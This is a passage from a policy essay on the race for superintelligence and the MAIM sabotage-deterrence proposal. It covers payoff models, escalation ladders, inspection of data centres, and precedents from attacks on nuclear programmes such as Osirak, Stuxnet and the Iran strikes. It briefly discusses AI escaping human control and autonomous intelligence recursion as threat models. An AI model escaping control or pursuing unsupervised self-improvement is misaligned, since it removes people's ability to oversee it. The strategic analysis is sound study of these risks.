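which is true whenever *p* is more than one in nine. With so low a threshold, even imperfect inspections could give each side enough confidence. But the result depends heavily on the 2 points for racing alone. If that outcome were worth 9, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in the other, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better. Someone who believes that the United States could control superintelligence, and would use it well, might reasonably give it more than 10.

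Another of their examples shows how fear can push a state into a bid it considers dangerous. Suppose Washington believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, but that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, with equally bad results. A government concerned only with survival would build it. The same government would hold back if an agreement reduced the risk from China to below 10 per cent.

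Katzke and Futerman therefore want a treaty with verification, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also fears that a state that expected to be subjugated might start a preventive war, and he too prefers mutual restraint and assurance. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and shows that adding the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation can create the conditions for cooperation. This fits the trust dilemma, since greater shared danger makes racing alone less attractive.

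### Rivals that might hold back

A rival that does not believe in superintelligence has no reason to attack a project that aims to build it. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) summarises a RAND study on whether the race for advanced AI makes war more likely. His answer is that it does, if people believe in powerful AI. Clark finds it awkward that explaining the technology to policymakers might therefore make conflict more likely, since keeping them ignorant seems crazy to him.

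Katzke and Futerman reply that if China were unaware of superintelligence, the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. But an American government might see China's inattention as a reason to build superintelligence, so that it could finish before China noticed. The plan's more serious weakness is that China's disbelief may not last. Aschenbrenner himself expects a frightening demonstration of AI to start the American project, and Chinese leaders would presumably learn of it too. Their estimate of *q* could rise from almost nothing to an alarming level within weeks.

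A rival may also hold back because it hopes to catch up or win. Suppose China thinks it has an even chance of reaching superintelligence before the Americans, and so halves *q* to 0.15. Sabotage is then worth 12.5 instead of 20. China would also have more to lose from sabotage, because the United States could retaliate against a Chinese project that might still succeed. This may be fairly close to the present situation, with the best Chinese models some months behind the American ones.

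But the hope of catching up restrains a rival only while the race stays close, and advocates of dominance want a lead that nobody can overcome. Katzke and Futerman point out that a close race would also remove the spare time that a leader is supposed to use for safety. If an American recursion suddenly opened a wide gap, China would lose that hope just when the danger seemed greatest. Russia would be less restrained, since it has a large nuclear arsenal to protect and may have little hope of catching up without an AI industry comparable to America's or China's.

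Stealing the model is a safer way for a rival to deal with an American lead than attacking the project. If Chinese spies could copy the model, an attack might only destroy something that China was about to obtain. The possibility of theft also lowers *L*, because a rival with its own copy would not be at Washington's mercy. Katzke and Futerman argue that this creates a dilemma for the United States. If spies can get in, rivals may keep pace with the project and eliminate its lead, but if spies can't get in, rivals may decide to attack.

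In practice, a country with far more chips could keep an advantage even after a theft, because a stolen model still needs chips to run on. A copy that arrived six months late might also be of little use during a fast recursion. Even so, the dilemma exposes a conflict in plans like Gladstone's, which put security first. Better security would remove theft as an alternative to attack and deprive China of inside information about what the project was for.

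Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways these pressures could lead to war. They judged the probability low in absolute terms, which suggests that an attacker would usually lose more than it gained. They also found that a preventive war seemed more likely to come from an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The attacker might then be the country that built AGI first, striking rivals before they could build their own. A Chinese government that expected this would have another reason to act before the United States built AGI.

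## How the threat of sabotage is meant to restrain a leader

Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone adopts their strategy. They hope MAIM will make that sabotage predictable. If the leading state knows what its rivals are watching for and how they would respond, it can avoid provoking them, and they have less reason to strike early based on a guess.

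### What rivals would watch for

The main trigger for sabotage is an intelligence recursion, in which AIs build the next generation of AI by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were doing this. AI that merely assists human researchers does not count. They reject "AGI" as a trigger because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid. MAIM is meant to deter the leader only from one especially dangerous route to superintelligence, so companies could go on training and selling AI.

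No American laboratory is known to have crossed this line, but autonomy increases gradually. If the share of Google DeepMind's code changes that need a person's help fell from 88 per cent to 50 and then to 5, no particular day would mark the start of a recursion. A rival that waited for the share to reach zero might act too late.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has argued that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections it would take months or years. The disagreement is largely about how much AI would speed up research. If superintelligence is five years of ordinary progress away, a tenfold speed-up would produce it in six months and a hundredfold speed-up in 18 days.

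Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, give the general condition that rivals must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If detection takes two months and the response takes one, rivals would have three months to spare with a breakout time of six months, but would be too late if it were 18 days.

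Detection may be the harder part. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a recursion could begin inside data centres that looked unchanged from outside.

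### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile acts, ordered from mild to severe, that states use to signal and to limit a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues put espionage at the bottom, because a state must know what its rival is doing before deciding whether to interfere. Covert sabotage comes next, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI, are at the top. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that Hendrycks and colleagues present physical attack as a last resort.

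The mild steps are meant as warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to apply pressure gradually, so that each step conveys growing alarm and a willingness to go further. If talks have failed to establish limits, a state can use early sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed one. Covert sabotage can slow a project down, but it is a poor warning, because a laboratory that mistakes it for a software fault will learn nothing about anyone's limits.

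MAIM also requires that rivals have options short of a missile attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. A rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

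Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to build large data centres far from cities, much as they did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. They also want states to avoid protecting AI projects against spying, hacking and physical attack where rivals could see this as a drastic escalation. A heavily fortified data centre would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason, because a shield would have made a first strike more tempting.

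The no-hardening rule is awkward because data centres also need protection from criminals and terrorists. According to Barnett and Scher, security would have to be strong enough to stop these groups from stealing a model, but weak enough for other governments to see what the project was doing and sabotage it. Few engineers would know how to design such security, and few American officials would want it. The security measures in the White House's June 2026 memorandum are roughly the opposite of what MAIM recommends.

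Inspection would reduce the need for spying. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to verify where AI chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, which might confirm, without revealing trade secrets, that a site was not running a recursion. The original paper also raises the idea of joint off-switches that governments could use to halt a dangerous project without attacking it. Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let each other fly reconnaissance aircraft over their territory. They would also lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922.

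Barnett and Scher observe that with enough of these changes MAIM would resemble the system they prefer, in which countries monitor each other's AI work and can jointly shut down the dangerous parts. MAIM therefore covers a wide range of policies, from spying and sabotage with better communication to something close to arms control. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal forms need no new treaty, while the more stable ones include verification and enforcement.

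Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence whose stability they can verify. In the original paper, growing wealth and better relations would eventually allow a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. An American government that accepted MAIM would therefore be agreeing to get superintelligence later and to share it.

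### Denial without retaliation

Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an enemy attacks, whereas under MAIM, rivals act before the harm occurs. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM therefore needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since a leader that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start, even if it would never learn who had sabotaged it.

Mazarr thinks this reverses Cold War logic. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape the consequences, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. He and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had warned in 2025 that two countries studying each other's AI for signs of danger could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence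 dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer if states would resort to sabotage anyway, but if they would otherwise hold back, a doctrine specifying when to attack could make things worse.

Hendrycks and Khoja also object to critics who judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They have a point, because the mechanisms differ. But this also makes the long record of nuclear deterrence weak evidence that MAIM would work, since a threat of sabotage has to make the attempt itself not worth the risk.

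### Whether the leader would stop

Suppose that giving up is worth 0 to the leader, success is worth 100, and sabotage would cost it *k*. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of sabotaging the project, and it otherwise succeeds, the bid is worth

0.2 × 100 − 0.8*k* = 20 − 0.8*k*

The threat deters the leader only if *k* exceeds 25. For any chance of sabotage *p*, the cost has to exceed 100(1 − *p*)/*p*.

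| Chance of sabotage | Cost needed to deter the leader |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 25 |
| 90% | 11 |
| 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 1 |

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in their 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, that *k* would be small. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops development itself or a rival destroys the programme, so the leader might as well try. If *k* were zero, the leader would go ahead unless sabotage was certain. Mueller makes a related point about denial in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, where he argues that a state has little reason not to make an attempt with little downside, even if the odds of success are minuscule. He was writing about attacks on AI projects, but the reasoning applies equally well to the projects themselves.

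The leader might also try again. If the odds stayed the same, the threshold would still be 25, but a bid would become more attractive whenever *k* was below it. With *k* at 10, a single attempt is worth 12, while being able to keep trying until one succeeds is worth 60. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since defences improve and rivals may run out of methods. If that happened, the chance of sabotage would fall with each attempt, and the *k* needed to deter the leader would rise.

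Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. If rivals threatened to sabotage recursions in particular, the state might choose slower and less risky methods. It would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it ignored repeated warnings and refused inspection, it would confirm its hostile intentions, and other states could justify stronger measures. They doubt that any government expecting all this would bid for dominance regardless of the consequences.

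Much of this reply amounts to conceding the objection, because sabotage would slow a determined leader but not stop it. Delay is still useful, especially if researchers use the time to learn how to control AI. The rest depends on raising *k* through the threat of wider conflict, which is deterrence by punishment, even though Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need retaliation.

They could make a better argument from the trigger they chose. The RAND comparison holds if stopping means closing down the AI programme, but a leader that gives up only recursion keeps its data centres, models and customers. A destructive attack would put all of these at risk. The four largest American builders of data centres plan to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects this year, so *k* could be very large.

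Covert sabotage that merely spoiled a training run would restrain a leader much less than a more severe attack would. This is a serious weakness in MAIM, because the easiest attacks for rivals to make are also the easiest for the leader to absorb. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over apparently harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. They think states might still risk war to prevent a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Severe threats would then be most believable once a recursion was visible, which supports using recursion as the trigger but leaves little time to carry them out.

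The example also assumes that giving up is worth 0 to Washington, but that value depends on what China does. If Washington expects China to continue and values giving up at −20, sabotage has to inflict a loss of more than 50 to deter it. If inspectors can show that China has stopped too, and Washington values a mutual halt at 10, a loss above 12.5 is enough. Better evidence about Chinese laboratories might therefore restrain the United States more than a threat of heavier damage would.

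### Why fear of disaster may not be enough

A leader might be expected to stop out of fear that its own AI would escape control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason for doubt. The paper compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike succeeds with probability π and brings a gain *V*. A failed strike brings a disaster of size *D*, and attacking costs *I* in any case. The attacker is indifferent when

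π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

so the gain needed to justify an attack is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With π at 0.2, *D* at 25 and *I* at 0, this comes to 100, as in the leader's decision above. A worse disaster raises the threshold, which is how nuclear deterrence works.

In the paper's model of the AGI race, by contrast, *D* has no effect on the threshold. A state that waits does not make a global catastrophe any less likely, because its rival may cause one instead. The size of the disaster therefore gives it no reason to hold back.

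The result depends on the assumption that waiting achieves nothing, which MAIM is meant to change. If the threat of sabotage held back both sides, a state that waited would face a smaller risk, and a state that went ahead would itself lose something. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, uses a mathematical model to argue, more hopefully, that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

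### What the United States would gain

Accepting vulnerability to Chinese sabotage while ahead would seem an odd concession to many Americans. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) answer a similar objection to their proposal that the United States reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that this reassurance is meant to benefit the United States by making a very damaging preventive war less likely. During the Cold War, American planners sometimes designed nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

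The United States would also gain a limit on China's project. Each side in a race tries to slow the other, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence slows both. That limit would be more valuable to a country that feared losing its lead than to one confident of keeping it.

The danger of losing control is a further reason. In the invented odds given earlier for an American project, the chance of a controlled monopoly was 28 per cent and the chance of losing control was 14 per cent. If Washington values a monopoly at 100 and loss of control at −100, the bid is worth 28 − 14 = 14 before any sabotage. If it considers loss of control twice as bad, at −200, the bid is worth 28 − 28 = 0. A president who held the second view would have no reason to bid, and would mainly want to be sure that nobody else did.

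### Whether the vulnerability is mutual

All of these benefits depend on China being vulnerable too, but limits on recursion would hurt the leader more. Mueller suggests that China might prefer a "fast follower" strategy, letting American companies do the pioneering work and expecting to put AGI to better use. A government with that plan would give up little by promising not to start a recursion first.

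China could also watch the United States more easily than the United States could watch China. Beijing can read Anthropic's securities filings and METR's assessment of the company, even if much of the evidence in the assessment is redacted. Mueller describes China's AI enterprise as more centrally controlled, which would probably make its decisions harder for outsiders to follow.

Deterrence between the United States and Russia would be even more one-sided, because Russia could attack American data centres but has no comparable AI industry for the United States to sabotage in return. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that countries with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models.

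The United States could escape the threat of sabotage altogether if it moved fast enough. Mazarr argues that whichever side reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack. He also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A national project might make such an attack easier by pooling the country's chips in a few secure compounds.

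Two proposals from RAND in 2026 would have the United States protect its AI instead of leaving it exposed. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium," Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence gathering, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, harden and disperse its AI facilities, and prepare society for disruption. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and want to deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress. An American government would find either proposal easier to accept than MAIM, because it could keep its lead and guard its laboratories.

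A leader well protected against sabotage would have less to fear from making a bid for dominance. Mazarr does not think this matters much, because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. If he is right, a bid for monopoly and a campaign of sabotage to prevent it would both be pointless. But if AI systems doing AI research did produce a sudden leap, his promises would come under the most strain just when rivals had few mild ways to stop the American project, because it was so well protected.

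## What past attacks on weapons programmes show

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents for their prediction that rivals would sabotage a bid for superintelligence. After the Second World War the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, argued for threatening the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both cases show that fear of a rival's future strength can lead sober people to consider war. But the United States attacked neither country, both got the bomb, and the attacks that did happen were on weaker states.

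### Moscow and Beijing

Russell feared that two hostile nuclear powers would eventually fight a war that destroyed civilisation. While only the United States had the bomb, he wanted the West to demand that Moscow accept international control of atomic energy, and to threaten war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give way but accepted that the West might have to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues say that he "proposed preventive nuclear strikes", which makes an ultimatum sound like a plan of attack. He also had no say in American policy. Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that other prominent people called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but no president ordered one.

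Kennedy had the power to act against China's nuclear programme, and in January 1963 his national security adviser told the head of the CIA that the programme and Cuba were the two issues that most concerned "the highest authority". The National Security Archive (2001), which publishes declassified documents, reports that Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending paramilitary teams to destroy them, and that American officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials. Fuhrmann adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons. Kennedy also had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet Union about China, though historians disagree about whether Kennedy had joint military action in mind.

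The administration never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Fuhrmann attributes the decision not to attack partly to the expected military costs. American officials had also come to think they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb "need impose no new military restrictions" on the American response to aggression in Asia, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably.

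The officials decided that *L*, the attack test's term for the loss from a rival's success, was small. That was reasonable, because a few Chinese bombs would not have disarmed the United States. Chinese leaders who expected an American superintelligence to disarm them would have no such reason to consider *L* small, so Kennedy's restraint is weak evidence that they would hold back.

### Heavy water in Norway

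The Allies feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German scientists wanted heavy water for a reactor, and their main source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. British commandos tried to reach it in 1942 and failed. Norwegian saboteurs trained in Britain blew up its production cells in February 1943, but the Germans repaired them. In November, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant. Fuhrmann says the raid set production back by a few months. When the Germans tried to move their heavy water to safety in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

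The Allied campaign against the German nuclear project worked because the Allies kept attacking the same chokepoint. They were already at war with Germany, so another raid carried little risk of escalation. Fear of what the project might achieve was enough to justify the attacks, though the Allies learned after the war that Germany had been nowhere near a bomb.

### Iraq and Syria

France had supplied Iraq with a research reactor, Osirak, which was under international inspection. Iran bombed it in September 1980, in the first days of the Iran-Iraq War, but did little damage. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, feared that Saddam Hussein would build several atomic bombs and use them to cause another Holocaust. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

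Supporters of preventive attack often cite Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a success. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that its effects were mixed. The raid triggered a new, covert weapons programme, but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route to a bomb. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to building a nuclear weapon. Her account draws on material that became available after the American invasion of 2003. According to a summary of it in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the programme before the raid lacked direction and the reactor was poorly suited to weapons work.

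Whether Israel's raid on Osirak sped up Iraq's effort to build a bomb depends on what Saddam would have done without it. The raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer if he would have let the programme drift, but it may have delayed it by years if he would have ordered a bomb anyway, perhaps during his long war with Iran. The evidence that the programme was drifting favours the first view. A strike meant to stop a project can persuade a half-committed government to pursue it seriously and in secret.

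Iraq's hidden plants were then harder to attack. During the 1991 Gulf War, many American bombs missed, and the United States did not bomb some sites because it did not know about them. American forces fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant in 1993 and, with Britain, struck Iraq again in 1998.

Syria is a better precedent for those who favour attack. In 2007 Israel discovered a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission militarily easy but feared "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning. Israel destroyed the reactor on its own that September, before it had begun operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, few foreign leaders complained, and Syria is not known to have tried again. But Syria had a single reactor and depended on foreign help, and a long civil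 war began there in 2011.

### Iran from Stuxnet to late 2026

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the nearest precedent for covert sabotage of an AI project. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never admitted it. The worm infected control systems at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while operators saw normal readings. The usual estimate is that it broke about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme range from a few months to about two years. Iran replaced the broken machines and continued enriching uranium.

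AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline* lists two more attacks on Natanz, in July 2020 and April 2021. Iran blamed Israel for the first, and Israel probably carried out the second. Five days after the second attack, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet and close to the 90 per cent used in weapons. Iran was negotiating with the United States at the time, so the decision may have been partly a bargaining move. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

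Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. Iran denied wanting a bomb, and American intelligence agencies believed it had stopped designing warheads in 2003. But they also thought Iran could build a weapon within three to six months if it chose to, as the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reported in May 2026. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running. The agencies then estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year, so attacks by two of the world's strongest air forces had delayed a possible weapon by about six months.

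The true delay could be longer, because Israel had also killed leading Iranian scientists. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, said that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* points out that American and Israeli assessments differed, even though Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu gave the same message in public.

The attack also left outsiders knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and international inspectors planned to visit it on the day the bombing started. Seventeen months later they had still not seen it and did not know exactly where it was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They can't account for the 440 kilograms of uranium either. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli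 strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without heavy transport.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Two months into this second war, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. American forces had concentrated on conventional targets, and the remaining uranium probably lay too deep for their bombs to reach. Meanwhile, Iran had severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and set off a global energy crisis.

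A truce in April and an interim deal in June did not settle the conflict. American strikes continued in July, and US intelligence judged them unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described alarm over another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands* reported that on 5 December Iran's foreign minister set out terms for new talks and said his country was also ready for a new war.

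### Data centres under attack

In early March 2026, during the same war, Iranian drones hit several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water used to fight the fires did further damage. In September Amazon said it could not recover the data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

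These attacks partly confirm Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that sabotage would be easy. Drones from a country under heavy bombardment put data centres of one of the world's richest companies out of action for at least six months. But most customers resumed work elsewhere using backups or copies. An AI developer could likewise keep copies of a model's weights in several places, although it would still lose the chips, which are scarce.

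Iran's attacks on Amazon were not preventive strikes on an AI project, however. The Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the company for supporting the US military. Iran was already at war with the United States and hit American property in small Gulf states, so a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas would be a far graver decision.

### When governments attack and when they hold back

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the main statistical study of decisions to attack nuclear programmes. It covers every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were driven mainly by fear of what the other country might do with a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps did not find that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers.

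Past violent conflict between the two countries strongly predicted an attack. The study's coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006; a positive coefficient means an attack is more likely. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. Another team got the same estimate in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but adds no new cases.

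Fuhrmann's survey also emphasises regime type. Every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit an autocracy, although democracies such as Britain, France and India also built the bomb. Fuhrmann adds that attackers look for a target with one vital facility, as Iraq and Syria had, and that high costs can deter them. The point about costs fits poorly with the statistical result. Perhaps fear explains why leaders consider an attack, while cost has more to do with whether they approve it.

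Many leaders did not approve. The table lists cases from the survey in which nobody attacked.

| Period | Would-be attacker | Target | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | United States | Soviet Union | No president ordered a strike |
| Early 1960s | United States | China | Washington judged the costs too high |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | Israel struck first and destroyed Egypt's air force |
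| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | The border crisis eased |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Washington would not help |
| 1981 | Libya | Israel | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | Indian leaders feared condemnation |
| 1984 | Pakistan | India | The crisis passed |
| 1991–94 | South Korea, then the United States | North Korea | The United States and North Korea made a deal |

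That makes ten countries that considered attacking but did not, counting a country again for each new target. By the same count, with the wartime Allies as one attacker, ten went ahead: eight in Fuhrmann's survey, and since then Israel and the United States against Iran. At least five of these ten attacked during wars that had already begun. States have probably considered and rejected attacks more often than the table shows, because secret discussions leave less evidence than attacks do. Some decisions were close, such as Indira Gandhi's approval of a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, which she called off at the last minute.

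### How far the record applies to AI

Nobody has bombed the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed great power. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state in Fuhrmann and Kreps's survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed. The absence of attacks on great powers is the strongest historical evidence for advocates of dominance. It also limits what we can learn about AI from the survey, since the threat of retaliation may have failed to deter the other attackers only because their targets had no nuclear weapons.

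Some predictors of past attacks on weapons programmes suggest a higher risk of attack for an American AI project, and others suggest a lower one. The United States and China have a history of violent conflict, having fought in Korea. But the United States is a democracy, though that may not reassure an authoritarian rival. Its AI industry also has no single vital facility, though a national project might create one.

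Defenders of MAIM can answer that no nuclear programme since 1945 has threatened to disarm a great power. The Manhattan Project is a closer parallel, since it gave the United States a temporary monopoly on a revolutionary weapon. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project and used them to copy the bomb, but it is not known to have tried to sabotage the work. This is only one case, and an imperfect one because the two countries were then allies against Germany, but it suggests that a rival with good spies might prefer stealing the technology to sabotaging it.

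Even a short delay could matter more in AI than it did in Iran. If China is six months behind, an attack that stopped American progress for six months would let it catch up, provided its own work continued. If the United States had already begun a recursion that sped up progress tenfold, a six-month halt would prevent the equivalent of five years of ordinary progress. But restoring backed-up software on spare chips may take far less time than rebuilding an enrichment plant.

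MAIM also requires the threat of attack to stop governments from trying, and the record on this is poor. Germany rebuilt its heavy water plant, Iraq started a secret programme after Osirak, and Iran enriched more after each round of sabotage. Fear of attack may have kept other governments from ever beginning a programme, but those cases would not appear in these histories. The known successes were temporary. North Korea accepted limits in 1994, when Washington was prepared to risk war, and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran suspended enrichment in October 2003, months after the United States invaded Iraq, and announced in 2006 that it would resume. In both cases the threat came with negotiations, which the minimal form of MAIM does not require.

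## First reply: hide the project, harden it or outrun the saboteur

Germany, Iraq and Iran were all weaker than the countries that attacked their weapons programmes. An advocate of dominance can accept that record and still argue that the United States would do better. Rivals can't stop a project if they don't know how far it has got, if they can't damage it much, or if it finishes before they act.

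### How well the Manhattan Project kept its secret

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to make sure each worker knew only enough to do one job. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and most of the workers at Oak Ridge had no idea what they were making. This secrecy kept the bomb out of the newspapers until August 1945, but the Soviet Union still found out about it.

The secrecy itself was an early clue. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were trying to build a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, later gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, who joined the laboratory at 18, separately described the same design, so the Soviets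 could check one account against the other. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and Hall's spying did not become public until the 1990s.

The stolen bomb design was of limited use until 1949, when Soviet plants had made enough plutonium. A stolen AI model would be useful sooner because it is a finished product, though the thief would need chips to run it. Spies could also tell their government when to attack an AI project and what to hit, so a project that can't keep them out can't rely on secrecy to protect it from sabotage.

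### What would give a modern project away

Gladstone's specialists expected electricity use to reveal a national project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a government also could not easily hide frontier AI data centres underground, because they are so large and give off so much heat. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, including transformers and generators. Beijing might therefore learn of a huge American building programme from its own factories' orders.

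If several hundred well-known researchers suddenly left San Francisco for a remote site, their absence would be as suspicious as the silence that Flerov noticed. AI researchers also gossip. The founders of Gladstone were hearing about companies' confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were still independent researchers.

Research ideas may be the hardest thing to protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues explain that ideas are easy to leak because of the same qualities that make them valuable, such as being compact and widely applicable. Researchers told Gladstone that some individual ideas could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. Staff at one laboratory joked that they were "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying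 on everything they did.

Gladstone's claims rest largely on anonymous interviews, and people worried about security were probably the most willing to talk. But Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made a similar complaint in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the labs measured their security against "random tech startups" and could barely keep out amateur hackers.

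### What secrecy could still hide

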